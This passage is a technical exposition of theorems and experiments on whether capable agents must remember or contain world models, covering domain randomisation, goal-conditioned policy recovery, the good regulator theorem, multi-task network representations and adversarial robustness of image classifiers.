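For example, a wheeled robot has to turn left at a junction, but in some episodes its steering is reversed. A gentle bend before the junction lets it detect the reversal. Every good policy passes through the junction, where the correct command is "left" in the normal domain and "right" in the reversed one. According to the theorem, an agent close enough to optimal in both domains must arrive at the junction with a different distribution of memories in each.

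How different depends on four numbers. The optimality error ε is how far the agent's expected score may fall short of the best possible in that domain. The reach probability ρ is the minimum chance that a good policy is at the junction at the relevant time. The discount factor γᵗ converts value at the junction into value at the start, and the value gap Δ is the least that a wrong command costs. For each domain, let

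η = ε / (ρ · γᵗ · Δ).

The total variation distance between the two distributions of memories is then at least 1 − η₁ − η₂. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

Suppose ε = 0.02, ρ = 1, γᵗ = 0.8 and Δ = 0.2 in both domains. Discounted to the start of the episode, a wrong command loses at least 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so an agent that loses at most 0.02 on average can give a wrong command in at most an eighth of episodes. It therefore says "left" at least seven eighths of the time when the steering is normal and at most one eighth of the time when it is reversed. The goal is the same in both domains and the command depends only on the goal and the memory, so the distributions of memories must differ at least as much as those of commands,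 which are at least 1 − 0.125 − 0.125 = 0.75 apart. If the two domains were equally common, someone who saw only the robot's memory at the junction could identify the domain correctly at least 87.5 per cent of the time.

At an error of 0.08 the bound drops to zero, because the robot could then afford to toss a coin at the junction.

Decision theorists already knew that an agent can act optimally under this kind of uncertainty by keeping a probability for each possible domain. The theorem adds that some difference in memory is necessary, however the agent produces it.

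### Telling domains apart without modelling them

The difference between the memories can be crude. If reversed steering always delayed the robot at the bend, a clock would be enough, because the theorem compares the memories when the robot reaches the junction in each domain, even if those times differ. Even a memory that records "reversed" contains nothing about how sharply the robot turns or what lies beyond the junction.

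Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give an example from control in which one stored number is enough. The state follows

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t),

where a is either 1.1 or −1.1. Without control, the state grows in both cases, but it keeps its sign in the first and changes sign at every step in the second. A controller u = k·x, which uses only the current state, needs a k between −2.1 and −0.1 for the first system and between 0.1 and 2.1 for the second. No k satisfies both.

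The rule u(t) = −0.21·x(t−1) stabilises both systems. Once the motion settles into its pattern, the previous state has the same sign as the current one if *a* is 1.1 and the opposite sign if *a* is −1.1, so the rule pushes the next state towards zero in both cases. The state then shrinks by about 15 per cent per step. For the same current state, the controller's memory differs between the two systems, but it contains no estimate of the parameter *a* and no forecast of the next state.

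The second theorem in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* describes what else a memory would need in order to contain a model. It introduces *probe goals*, which concern only the next step, such as being in the left-hand passage one step from now. The value of an action under that goal is the probability that the action leads there. A memory is *value-sufficient* if some fixed function can compute from it the value of every action under every probe goal, up to a small error.

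If these values are accurate to within 0.03 and the probe goals match the predictions of interest to within 0.02, the theorem guarantees a decoder that recovers the local effects of each action from the memory with an error of at most 2 × (0.03 + 0.02) = 0.1. Two histories that produce the same memory must give nearly the same probe values, so their next-step probabilities must be close. The decoder can therefore pick one history for each memory and return the true probabilities for that history.

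The premise already contains most of the conclusion, because a memory from which one can compute how likely each action is to lead to each place stores a model of the local dynamics. An agent can succeed without such a memory, even at the probe goals, because choosing the best action requires knowing only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

### The fork experiment

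The paper tests both theorems in a small gridworld. A corridor leads to a fork, where one three-cell arm goes up and another goes down, and the goal specifies which end to reach. In half of the episodes the commands "up" and "down" are swapped, and nothing in the corridor shows whether they are. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the correct end and a penalty of 0.01 for each step, and the episode ends after at most 50 steps.

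The researchers trained six kinds of agent for 5,000 episodes each, with eight runs per kind. Some were recurrent networks, which carry a set of numbers forward from one step to the next. Afterwards, they fitted a simple classifier to predict the domain from an agent's internal numbers at the fork, and trained a small network to predict the next cell from those numbers and the chosen action.

| Agent | Reached the right end | Domain guessed correctly on later visits to the fork | Error in predicting the next cell from the fork | Error from always guessing the commonest cell |
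|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% | 28% | 28% |
| Last three observations and the actions between them | 88% | 97% | 33% | 47% |
| Recurrent, sees positions | 75% | 97% | 17% | 46% |
| Recurrent, sees positions and its own actions | 78% | 100% | 28% | 48% |
| No memory, told the domain | 100% | – | 0% | 50% |
| Recurrent, told the domain | 78% | – | 0% | 52% |

On the first visit to the fork, the classifier was at chance for all four agents without a label. Once an agent with memory had tried an arm and come back, the classifier could identify the domain almost perfectly from the agent's internal state. An agent that always chose the same command for a given goal would have reached the right end half of the time. The memoryless agent did worse than that because it often dithered at the fork or went back into the corridor. The recurrent agent did no better with the label than without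 it, so its failures probably came from training difficulties rather than from not knowing the domain.

The prediction errors are harder to interpret. An ideal agent would try one arm and, if it was wrong, return and take the other, so it would leave the fork 1.5 times per episode on average. No agent could predict the result of the first departure better than chance, and this alone produces an error of one third. The agent with the last three observations had about this error, and it was the most successful of the agents that had to detect the domain. The recurrent agents may have had lower errors only because they went back to the fork more often.

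The gridworld also fails to meet the first theorem's premise. The theorem compares the agent with the best policy for its domain, and that policy never enters the wrong arm. An agent that reaches the fork without evidence of which domain it is in has at least an even chance of giving the wrong command in one of the two domains, and a wrong command adds two steps. With the experiment's rewards and discounting, the agent's expected loss in that domain is at least about 0.02, but the theorem covers only agents that lose less than about 0.01. The separation in the table appears on later visits to the fork, which the theorem does not cover, but similar reasoning explains it, because an agent that returns to the fork needs a record of what just went wrong.

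### The cost of finding out

An agent without a label for its environment has to give up some performance to gather evidence about it, unless the task supplies that evidence anyway, as it does at the bend. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) calculate how much performance is lost. They treat the simulator as a set of environments, one of which matches reality, and compare the policy that does best on average across the set with the best policy for the real environment.

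If the set of environments is finite and the agent can always get from any state to any other in a bounded expected time, the total loss over H steps grows no faster than roughly √H, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. If the environments also differ clearly from one another, the total grows only as a power of log H. Without memory, the loss can stay proportional to H in the worst case. The same can happen with memory if the agent can get stuck, since it may discover which environment it is in only after an irreversible mistake.

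So whether any agent can succeed depends partly on when the performance requirement begins to apply. The control theorem makes a similar allowance by requiring zero error only after the initial transients have died away. If low regret is required from the first step, no agent without a label can succeed in an environment like the gridworld.

### Betting on what comes next

*What Capable Agents Must Know* replaces near-optimality in every domain with a limit on average regret. After some history of observations and actions, the agent faces a *test*, which specifies a series of future actions and an event that may follow them. Before the actions are carried out, the agent bets at even odds on whether the event will happen.

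Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but the event has a 75 per cent chance after one and a 25 per cent chance after the other. An agent whose memory is the same after both must bet the same way in each case. Averaged over the two, it wins half the time, while an agent that can tell them apart wins three quarters of the time. The paper measures regret as a share of the best achievable success rate, so the first agent's regret is one third.

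This is the core of the paper's no-aliasing theorem, where *aliasing* means having the same memory after histories that call for different bets. If the two chances lie at least γ above and below one half, the average regret is at least

q · 2γ / (1 + 2γ),

where q is the share of cases in which the agent aliases two such histories. For γ = 0.25 the fraction is one third, so an average regret of 0.02 leaves room for aliasing in at most 6 per cent of cases. The agent may do badly in a few rare domains as long as its average stays low.

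As a corollary, two agents with vanishing regret on the same tests must both preserve every confident distinction that the tests require. If neither agent's memory makes further distinctions, the two memories are the same up to relabelling. A different set of tests could lead to different memories.

By the theorem, memories must differ, but even perfect bets need not reveal the probabilities behind them. The probabilities of every test after a given history make up the *predictive state*. The paper's counterexample is a hidden device that has been set to either 0 or 1 and will show that digit forever, where r is the probability that the digit is 0. Whenever r is above one half, the best bet on any test is "yes" if the event would happen with a run of zeros and "no" otherwise. An agent in a world where r = 0.6 would therefore make the same bet on every test as an agent in a world where r =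 0.9.

Bets at other odds remove the ambiguity. Suppose the agent has to choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and that the question is repeated for lotteries with chances of 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 per cent. If r = 0.6, an optimal agent prefers to bet on a 0 in six of the ten cases, and if r = 0.9, in nine. The share of cases is an estimate of r. With K lotteries and an average regret of δ, the mean squared error of such estimates is at most

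2δ + 1/(4K²).

For K = 10 and δ = 0.005, the bound is 0.0125, so a typical error is about 11 percentage points. With a single lottery at 50 per cent, the bound is 0.25 even for a perfect agent, and we learn only whether r is above one half.

The lotteries serve the same purpose as the known chance of removing a sprout in the flowerpot example. They also let us infer from the agent's behaviour much of what value-sufficiency assumed. The agent's bets depend on its history only through its memory, so a memory that supports good bets at all these odds must store the approximate probabilities. If the probabilities for a finite set of tests also update linearly after each observation, and the estimates are accurate enough, the update rule can be recovered too.

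These results depend on which questions the agent has to answer. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) gives the extreme example of an agent that observes nothing. This agent has to know how the world behaves to choose well if its goals refer to the world's hidden states, but it can be optimal without that knowledge if its goals refer only to its observations.

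There is some evidence that trained networks keep track of probabilities. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained networks with memory on families of prediction tasks and repeated gambles with unknown odds, then compared the networks with agents that update their probabilities exactly as the evidence warrants. The networks and these agents behaved alike, and each could approximately simulate the other's internal computation.

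### What the memory holds and what the rule holds

The argument about memory closely resembles one in control theory. When the error is zero, the integrator's state must differ between plants with different gains, just as the robot's memory must differ at the junction.

The integrator's state must also sustain itself while the error is zero, so the controller's rule has to copy the exosystem's. The theorems about separating memories concern only what an agent must have stored by the time it acts, and they leave the rule that produces the memory almost entirely open. An agent can keep receiving informative observations, so it doesn't need to generate anything by itself.

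The memory must therefore track what varies between domains, unlike the classical internal model, which copies what stays fixed. This role is closer to that of the controller's state in adaptive regulation, which carries information about an unknown frequency or gain. Features that all the domains share, such as the layout of the corridor, may be built into the network's weights, but the separation theorem does not show that the weights contain a model of them.

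Fujinami and colleagues draw the same comparison, noting that training on randomised dynamics becomes similar to adaptive control, which is generally intractable, if the controller can use its history without restriction. They therefore study linear controllers that use a fixed number of recent states. In one simulation, they sampled ten inverted pendulums, with masses and lengths between 0.5 and 5, and looked for one controller to balance them all. The control cost began to fall substantially only when the controller could use five successive states.

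More memory does not always help a linear controller. If the gain may again be reversed, so that the state follows x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t) plus noise with b either 1.1 or −1.1, no linear controller can stabilise both systems, however long its memory. A nonlinear controller could push the system hard enough for the effect to stand out from the noise, record which way the state moved, and choose the direction of later pushes accordingly.

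### A cautious policy

An agent does not need to detect a difference between domains if one way of acting is good enough in all of them. Suppose a walking robot has to cross a floor that may be dry or icy, and the two look the same. It scores 1 for getting across, minus 0.01 for each second it takes, and 0 if it falls.

| | Dry floor | Icy floor |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 0.90 (10 seconds) | 0 (falls) |
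| Shuffle | 0.85 (15 seconds) | 0.85 (15 seconds) |

If the robot's score may fall 0.05 short of the best on each floor, it can shuffle everywhere, and its memory need not contain anything about the ice. If the score may fall only 0.02 short, the robot has to run on at least 60 per cent of dry floors but on less than 3 per cent of icy ones, so it must tell them apart. The tolerance therefore determines whether the robot must detect the ice, just as a small tolerance for error allowed proportional feedback to pass without an integrator.

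*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* excludes such cases by assuming that the two domains have no good action in common at the shared state. Without that assumption, two domains can have very different dynamics without requiring the agent to remember anything. The no-aliasing theorem has the same exception, because an agent offered even odds on an event should make the same bet whether the event's chance is 60 or 90 per cent.

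Training on randomised physics often produces caution of this kind. *FADA* (2026), a paper on adapting humanoid robot controllers, describes policies trained with broad randomisation as often overly conservative. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares how closely a robot follows a commanded forward speed after training with three ranges of randomisation. The typical error was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow range, 0.20 with the middle one and 0.27 with the wide one. According to the paper, very wide ranges can reduce performance under normal conditions because the policy learns to be conservative.

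The puck experiment suggests how much a single way of acting can achieve. On the real arm, a policy with memory succeeded in 89 per cent of 28 trials. A policy that saw only the current state and the target, but had trained on the same randomised physics, succeeded in 67 per cent of 12 trials. A similar memoryless policy trained without randomisation failed in all 10 trials. In simulation, where Peng and colleagues could run many more tests, the policies succeeded in 91, 83 and 51 per cent of trials respectively. Memory helped, but most of the gain in simulation came from randomised training alone, even though 95 quantities varied.

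## Many goals in one fixed environment

Robots trained on randomised physics learn one task in many environments. Requiring competence at many tasks in one environment can also rule out agents that know nothing about their surroundings. Under this condition, the recovery theorem in *General agents contain world models* shows that an observer can work out the environment's dynamics from a competent agent's policy.

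The paper compares this with two older problems. In planning, one works out a policy from a known environment and goal. In inverse reinforcement learning, one infers the goal from the environment and the policy. Here the observer infers the environment from the goals and the policy. A policy for a single goal would usually fit many environments, so the observer must see how the agent acts under many goals.

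### Goals made of several steps

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, in which the agent always sees the current state. An action taken in one state leads to another state with a fixed *transition probability*. The agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other.

The simplest goals are to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. Several of these goals can form a sequence to be completed in order, and the number of goals in the sequence is its *depth*. An agent meets a *composite goal* by completing any one of several sequences, and the goal's depth is that of the longest one. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

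The agent has a *goal-conditioned policy*, so its actions depend on the goal it receives and on what has happened so far. Its *failure rate* δ limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. The theorem assumes that the agent stays within this limit for every composite goal up to some depth n.

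### How a choice between two goals reveals a probability

Suppose a robot stands at a shelf and tries to grip a jar. Each attempt succeeds with probability P = 0.7, and the robot can always return to the shelf and try again. An observer gives it the goal of either pressing a blue button and then succeeding in at most k of the next ten attempts, or pressing a red button and then succeeding in more than k. The robot has to make the ten attempts but can't influence how many succeed, so it can only improve its chance of meeting the goal by choosing the right button.

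| k | Chance of at most k successes (blue) | Chance of more than k successes (red) | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Blue |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Blue |

A perfect agent switches from red to blue at k = 7. An observer who doesn't know P can estimate it as 7/10 = 0.7. The agent would switch at the same point for any P between about 0.65 and 0.74, so ten attempts give only a rough estimate.

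An agent with δ = 0.1 must also switch at 7, because pressing blue at k = 6 would give it a 35 per cent chance when 65 per cent was available. An agent with δ = 0.5 may press blue at k = 6, since 35 is more than half of 65, and may press red at k = 7, since 38 is more than half of 62. Its switch can come at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate can be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

Like the chance of removing a sprout in the flowerpot example and the lotteries in the betting example, the threshold k is a known quantity that the observer varies until the agent's choice flips. But here the observer needs no external source of chance, because repeating the uncertain action provides the comparison. The repetition requires deep goals. Ten attempts need a depth of 21, with two steps for each attempt and one for the button.

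### The size of the error

Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ of any transition probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the right side is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. For a depth of 1,001 and a failure rate of 0.9, it is √(0.5/100), or about 0.071. So an agent that may do only a tenth as well as the best one reveals its environment about as precisely as the first agent if its goals are ten times as deep.

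In the second case, a depth of 1,001 allows 500 attempts, of which about 250 succeed when P is 0.5. The chance of more than 300 successes is only a few in a million. An agent that chose that option over "at most 300" would have far less than a tenth of the best agent's chance of reaching the goal, so even an allowed failure rate of 0.9 rules out that choice. Long repetition turns small differences in probability into near certainties, so even a very poor agent has to choose correctly here.

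For nearly perfect agents, the error shrinks faster with depth, roughly as δ/√n plus a term proportional to 1/n. The bound is weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If P is 0.001, the error at a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 may be as large as 0.0047, almost five times P. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's condition without learning that the event is possible.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

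The formula gives no useful bound at a depth of 1. This could be because short-sighted agents don't need a model, or because the proof is too weak to show that they do. Richens and colleagues address this question with a second theorem about *myopic* goals, which the agent must achieve immediately after its first action. Even a policy that is optimal for all of these goals implies no bound on any transition probability.

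For example, a robot has to light a lamp at the next step and can use either of two switches. It picks the better switch whether the two work with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.6 and 0.5, so it only has to know which is better. The general proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Any policy is optimal there for an immediate goal, whatever the transition probabilities are. An observer who sees only the policy cannot rule out this kind of environment, and so cannot rule out any value of any one probability.

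This result depends on myopic goals being defined only in terms of the environment's states and actions. The lottery bets in *What Capable Agents Must Know* reveal probabilities even when the event is only one step away. Goal depth matters because, over more steps, the environment's own chance outcomes can serve as the lotteries.

### Recovering a model from imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where an action could lead to at most five states. Each agent first gathered experience by acting at random for 500 to 10,000 steps, and the researchers trained ten agents for each amount of experience. They then queried the agents with a simpler either-or goal, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures.

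The agents fell well short of the theorem's premise because, however much experience they had, they had essentially no chance of success on some goals that the best agent had a chance of achieving. A failure rate of 1 makes the bound meaningless, but recovery still worked. These are the average errors in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
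|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper questions helped the experienced agents most, but going beyond a depth of 50 made little difference for any agent. The remaining error probably came from the agents' own estimates. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times on average. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations produces a typical error of about 0.03, the same as the error that remained with the deepest questions.

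The experiment's main limitation is that every agent learned an explicit model of the environment and planned with it. The procedure recovered that model without direct access to it, which confirms that the questions can extract an existing model, even from an agent that often fails. But the experiment gives no evidence about whether agents that learn by trial and error, without an explicit model, come to satisfy the theorem's premise.

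### Average regret and random choices

*What Capable Agents Must Know* replaces the limit on every goal with a limit on average regret. It uses the same either-or goals, averages over all thresholds and all combinations of state, action and next state, and allows the agent to choose at random. Instead of looking for a single switch, the observer adds up the probabilities with which the agent chooses "more than k" at each threshold. If the goals involve m attempts and the average regret is at most δ̄, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

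t/√m + δ̄/c,

plus a term proportional to 1/m. The constants t and c depend on how far from even the odds must be before the proof counts a choice as clearly wrong. If one option must have at least a 75 per cent chance, t is about 1.73 and c about 0.67. With 1,000 attempts and an average regret of 0.02, the two terms come to 0.055 and 0.03.

The first term shrinks as the goals get deeper, but the second does not. At an average regret of 0.5, the second term is 0.75, so the bound is not useful at any depth. In the original theorem, depth could compensate for a high failure rate only because the limit applied to every goal. An agent with a limit only on its average regret may do very badly on the goals that test one part of the environment, and deeper goals would not reveal what it knows about that part.

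Cifuentes examines random policies under the original limit in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. An agent that picks its button by tossing a fair coin succeeds half the time, whatever k is, so its failure rate never exceeds one half even though it has learned nothing about the jar. The theorem for random policies therefore requires δ to be below 0.5, and its bound is looser. For P = 0.5, a depth of 101 and δ = 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that never randomises.

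### What the test goals ask of an agent

The same paper extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment's state, or none of it. Such agents could still achieve the goals because the goals have no deadline, and an agent that moves at random in a finite environment of this kind will eventually reach any given state. For example, a robot in complete darkness could press a button and then wander until it had gripped ten times. It would do as well as a robot that could see, though it might never find out whether it had succeeded. It would only need to know which outcome is more likely.

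The extension holds only for goals about the environment's true states, not for goals about the agent's observations. Cifuentes also notes that a penalty for delay might make the result false, because wandering at random would no longer be the best policy.

Wandering also shows that depth alone is not enough. An agent that moves at random is certain to achieve every goal of the form "eventually reach the kitchen, then eventually the cellar, then eventually the roof". There are infinitely many such goals, of unlimited depth, and the same shortcut works for all of them. The either-or goals share no such shortcut because they force an irrevocable choice whose right answer depends on a transition probability, so a handful of them requires more of an agent than a million goals that one shortcut can achieve.

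The proof uses only some of the composite goals, about as many for each transition as there are thresholds. Even so, the environment in the experiment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so a test with 50 attempts would take about 100,000 questions. That number grows with the square of the number of states, so a complete test of an agent in the real world is infeasible.

The original goals are also awkward to write out. "At most six successes in ten attempts" is a choice among the hundreds of orders in which those successes might come. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough. The robot could be asked for either r successes in a row or s failures in a row. With P = 0.7, three successes have a chance of 0.343, one failure has a chance of 0.3 and four successes have a chance of 0.240. A perfect agent therefore prefers three successes to one failure,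 and one failure to four successes. These two choices place P between 0.68 and 0.72. For optimal agents, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n.

The simpler goals are much harder to achieve, however. Comparing 33 and then 34 successes with ten failures would narrow the range to between 0.697 and 0.701, but even the best agent would achieve such a goal only about six times in a million. It achieves each of the original goals at least half of the time. The theorem still requires the right choice, because the failure rate is relative to the best agent, but an agent that learned only from its successes would almost never get a signal that it had chosen well.

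### Agents that are good at some things

Real agents are better at some tasks than others, and two recent papers study what follows from this partial competence. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) gives a separate guarantee for each transition. It constructs goals that isolate the transition and uses the agent's performance on those goals alone to bound the error in the transition's estimated probability. It also relies on a low failure rate over short horizons, rather than using very deep goals to compensate for a high one.

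Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that agents that achieve intentions expressed in language must have partial world models. These models make predictions only for *affordances*, the combinations of state and action that serve some intention. In simulated tabletop tasks, searching with partial models earned higher rewards than searching with full ones, because there were fewer options to search.

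An agent with a single goal is the extreme case. A policy that is optimal for one reward does not contain full information about the environment, and *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates how much it does contain.

An agent's stored values can reveal more than its choices do. Many learning methods store *Q-values*, which estimate the total reward an agent will receive if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) proves that in finite, deterministic environments, for almost all reward assignments, the exact Q-values for just one goal determine where every action leads. Suppose three rooms are worth 10, 7 and 4 to the agent, and each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth. If an action earns nothing immediately and has a Q-value of 6.3, it must lead to the room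 worth 7.

This inference would fail if outcomes were random, because an even chance of reaching the rooms worth 10 and 4 is also worth 7 on average. Values for further goals that rank the rooms differently could distinguish the two cases. The number of goals an observer needs therefore depends on whether the observer sees only the agent's actions or also the values behind them.

### Storing information before the goal is known

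*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, by Wentworth, relied on a variety of tasks four years before the theorem of Richens and colleagues. In his repaired version, the gooder regulator theorem, the regulator has to summarise its data before it learns which game it will play.

Suppose a courier reads the weather data each morning, writes a note and throws the data away. The data may imply a 10, 40 or 90 per cent chance of snow. A job arrives at noon. If every job requires only a choice between the bicycle and the van, and the bicycle is better when the chance of snow is below 50 per cent, the note needs just two possible values. Now add jobs that require a choice between a mountain pass and the valley road, with the pass better when the chance is below 25 per cent. The 10 and 40 per cent days now call for different choices, so the note needs three possible values.

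The general proof has two parts. If two sets of data give the same probabilities for the system's states, the same play is best in every game, so a regulator that stores as little as possible gives them the same summary. If the probabilities differ, the best play differs in at least one game, so the summaries must differ too. Each summary therefore corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over the system's states.

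The theorem applies only to regulators that decide optimally and store as little as possible. A courier who kept all the weather data would do just as well. Ordinary training does not guarantee that a network stores the minimum.

The conclusion is about something inside the regulator, which a theorem about policies cannot establish, but it is weaker than the word "model" suggests. The courier's three notes could read A, B and C, which would correspond to the three chances of snow without containing any percentages. The courier's habits would then determine what to do with each letter. Wentworth acknowledges that the theorem leaves the encoding open. The theorem also assumes that the rules of every game are fixed, so the summary describes the system's present state and not how the system responds to actions.

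Likewise, a trained agent's weights retain something from the training data before the agent receives a goal. If the goal could be anything in a rich family, the weights have to retain whatever any of those goals might require. In this respect the two theorems rest on the same idea, although Richens and colleagues assume neither perfect decisions nor minimal storage.

### What stays fixed

In control terms, the goal corresponds to the reference and the environment to the plant. The reference varies while the plant stays fixed, and an observer can recover a model of the plant. The model in the internal model principle also describes what stays fixed, but structural stability varies the plant and holds the exosystem's dynamics fixed.

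The agent needs a model of the fixed plant partly because the either-or goals don't let it correct its choice. The robot presses a button before the first attempt and cannot change its choice once the attempts show that it chose badly. The integrator also faces a fixed plant, but it can track a reference of 10 or 12 without any record of the gain because it can keep correcting its input. Goals that let the robot correct its mistakes could be met with feedback and much less knowledge.

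This condition can always be met, unlike robustness to the unlabelled shifts that no agent can survive. The environment never changes and the agent receives the goal at the start, so every set of goals has an optimal policy. That policy meets the condition because the failure rate is measured only against what is achievable.

### Goals require less causal knowledge than shifts

Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with the earlier one about agents that cope with distribution shifts, and conclude that coping with shifts requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing many goals in one fixed environment. In their example, the environment's state consists of two variables, X and Y, and X influences Y within the same time step. The transition probabilities specify how likely each combination of X and Y is after each action. An agent can use these probabilities to plan optimally for any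 goal, but almost any such set of probabilities is equally compatible with Y influencing X.

The flowerpots make this concrete. Suppose that whenever the agent waits a day, it finds a pot in one of four conditions.

| | Sprout | No sprout |
|---|---|---|
| Wet soil | 60% | 7% |
| Dry soil | 20% | 13% |

An agent whose goals concern which pots it will find needs only this table. The table is the same whether water makes seeds sprout or the gardener waters the pots that already have sprouts. The agent needs to know which explanation is true only if it has to cope with a shift, such as someone soaking every pot.

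The agent does need some causal knowledge. If it can water the pots itself and the effect appears the next day, the transition probabilities include that effect. According to *What Capable Agents Must Know*, the recovered model predicts what will happen if the agent acts in a certain way, but generally not what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently. For example, if two treatments each cure half of all patients, those figures do not show whether they would cure the same half.

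"Strictly more" is correct only for variables that matter under both conditions. An agent with one utility function can cope with every shift without knowing anything about variables that don't affect that utility, though it needs deeper knowledge of the ones that do. Goals can involve any state of the environment, so an agent with many goals may need to know about parts of it that an agent with one task could ignore.

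### What training on many tasks does to a network

These theorems describe agents that are already competent. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, examines what training on several tasks does inside a network. The fixed world is a map of 5,075 real cities. Small versions of the networks behind language models learn to answer geometric questions about these cities, such as how far apart two of them are or whether two line segments cross. The networks are given only a number for each city, never its coordinates.

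Park first trained separate networks on each of seven tasks. The networks arranged the cities differently. Training on distances produced thread-like structures, while training on angles produced something closer to a flat map. Yet for most tasks, a weighted sum of a network's activations recovered each city's position, so training on one task was usually enough for a network to encode the map.

That is less surprising given the number of questions involved. The distance task alone covers almost 13 million pairs of cities, but the cities' positions amount to only about 10,000 numbers. By the standard of the theorems, a single task like this is already a large family of goals in the same fixed world, and few shortcuts could work for all of them.

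Training on more than one task made the networks more alike. Park measured their similarity with a score that compares how two networks arrange the same inputs, where 1 means the same arrangement apart from rotation and scale. Networks trained on two or three tasks scored about 0.85 in the middle layers, well above networks trained on one task, even when the two networks had no task in common. A network trained on all seven tasks arranged the cities in a recognisable world map. The networks trained on one task were also accurate, so the similarity came from the variety of tasks, not better performance.

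The results for the crossing task were different. No network learned it when trained only on that task, but every network learned it when also trained on any other task. Park suggests that the second task gave the network a usable map to build on.

Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic to the network trained on all seven tasks. If the network used a single map for every task, learning a new city's location through one task should have let it answer questions in the others. Further training on angles largely carried over to the other tasks, but after further training on distances, the network could use the new cities only in questions about distance. When the further training mixed several tasks, including some of these "divergent" ones made the results worse. A network can therefore perform well on every task in a family, and arrange its world as a map, without using that map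 to carry a new fact from one task to the others.

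## Adversarial inputs

Researchers call a test *adversarial* when an opponent picks the cases instead of leaving them to chance. The opponent may alter an input slightly without changing the right answer, choose a series of outcomes, or choose the agent's environment or goal. These are three different variation classes. A system can pass some of these tests without a model.

### Small changes that leave the answer alone

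An *adversarial example* is an input that an opponent has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. With images, the opponent may usually change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, the *perturbation radius*. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a typical radius is 0.031, or 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. A classifier is robust on an image if it correctly labels the original and every version within the radius.

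Here the image varies while its label stays fixed. The classifier must therefore be insensitive to the changes and give the same output for all of them, whereas a regulator must apply a new control input when the gain changes.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) shows that a simple classifier can be robust if the classes are far enough apart. The paper measures the distance between two images by the largest difference in any one pixel, and assumes that images from different classes are always at least 2r apart. Its classifier gives each image the label of the nearest class. Suppose an opponent changes a picture of a dog by less than r. The changed picture is less than r from the original, which belongs to the dog class, and more than r from every picture of a cat, because the original was at least 2r from those. The classifier therefore still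 labels it "dog".

Real image collections meet this condition, apart from a few duplicates and very noisy pictures. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, nearly seven times the usual radius of 0.031. A training image altered within that radius is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other. In a set of house numbers, the smallest distance between classes is 0.094, three times the radius.

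The nearest-class rule consists of a set of pictures and a way to measure distance. It contains no information about how the pictures came about, such as what a dog looks like from behind or how a pen forms a 7.

Yang and colleagues point out that their proof uses the distance to the whole class, including every picture that could ever belong to it, while an actual collection is finite. A new picture of a dog may be closer to a stored cat than to any stored dog, even if the classes are well separated. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) calls this a misalignment problem. So a rule that compares pictures with a finite collection is perfectly robust on the stored pictures but may mislabel new ones. Labelling new pictures correctly takes further knowledge, but ordinary accuracy already requires that knowledge. Given the full membership of each class, a classifier needs only a way to measure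 the distance between pictures to be robust as well.

The usual way to make a network robust is *adversarial training*, which trains it on altered inputs with the correct labels. Yang and colleagues found that networks trained with the most robust methods they tried did much better on training images than on new ones. This gap could mean that the networks had largely memorized their training images, but it does not prove it.

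### Robustness and the size of a network

Robust fitting does seem to require larger networks. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the *Lipschitz constant*, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose that a function with p adjustable parameters fits n training examples, each with d input numbers, more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Leaving out factors for the noise and some logarithms, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about

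√(nd/p).

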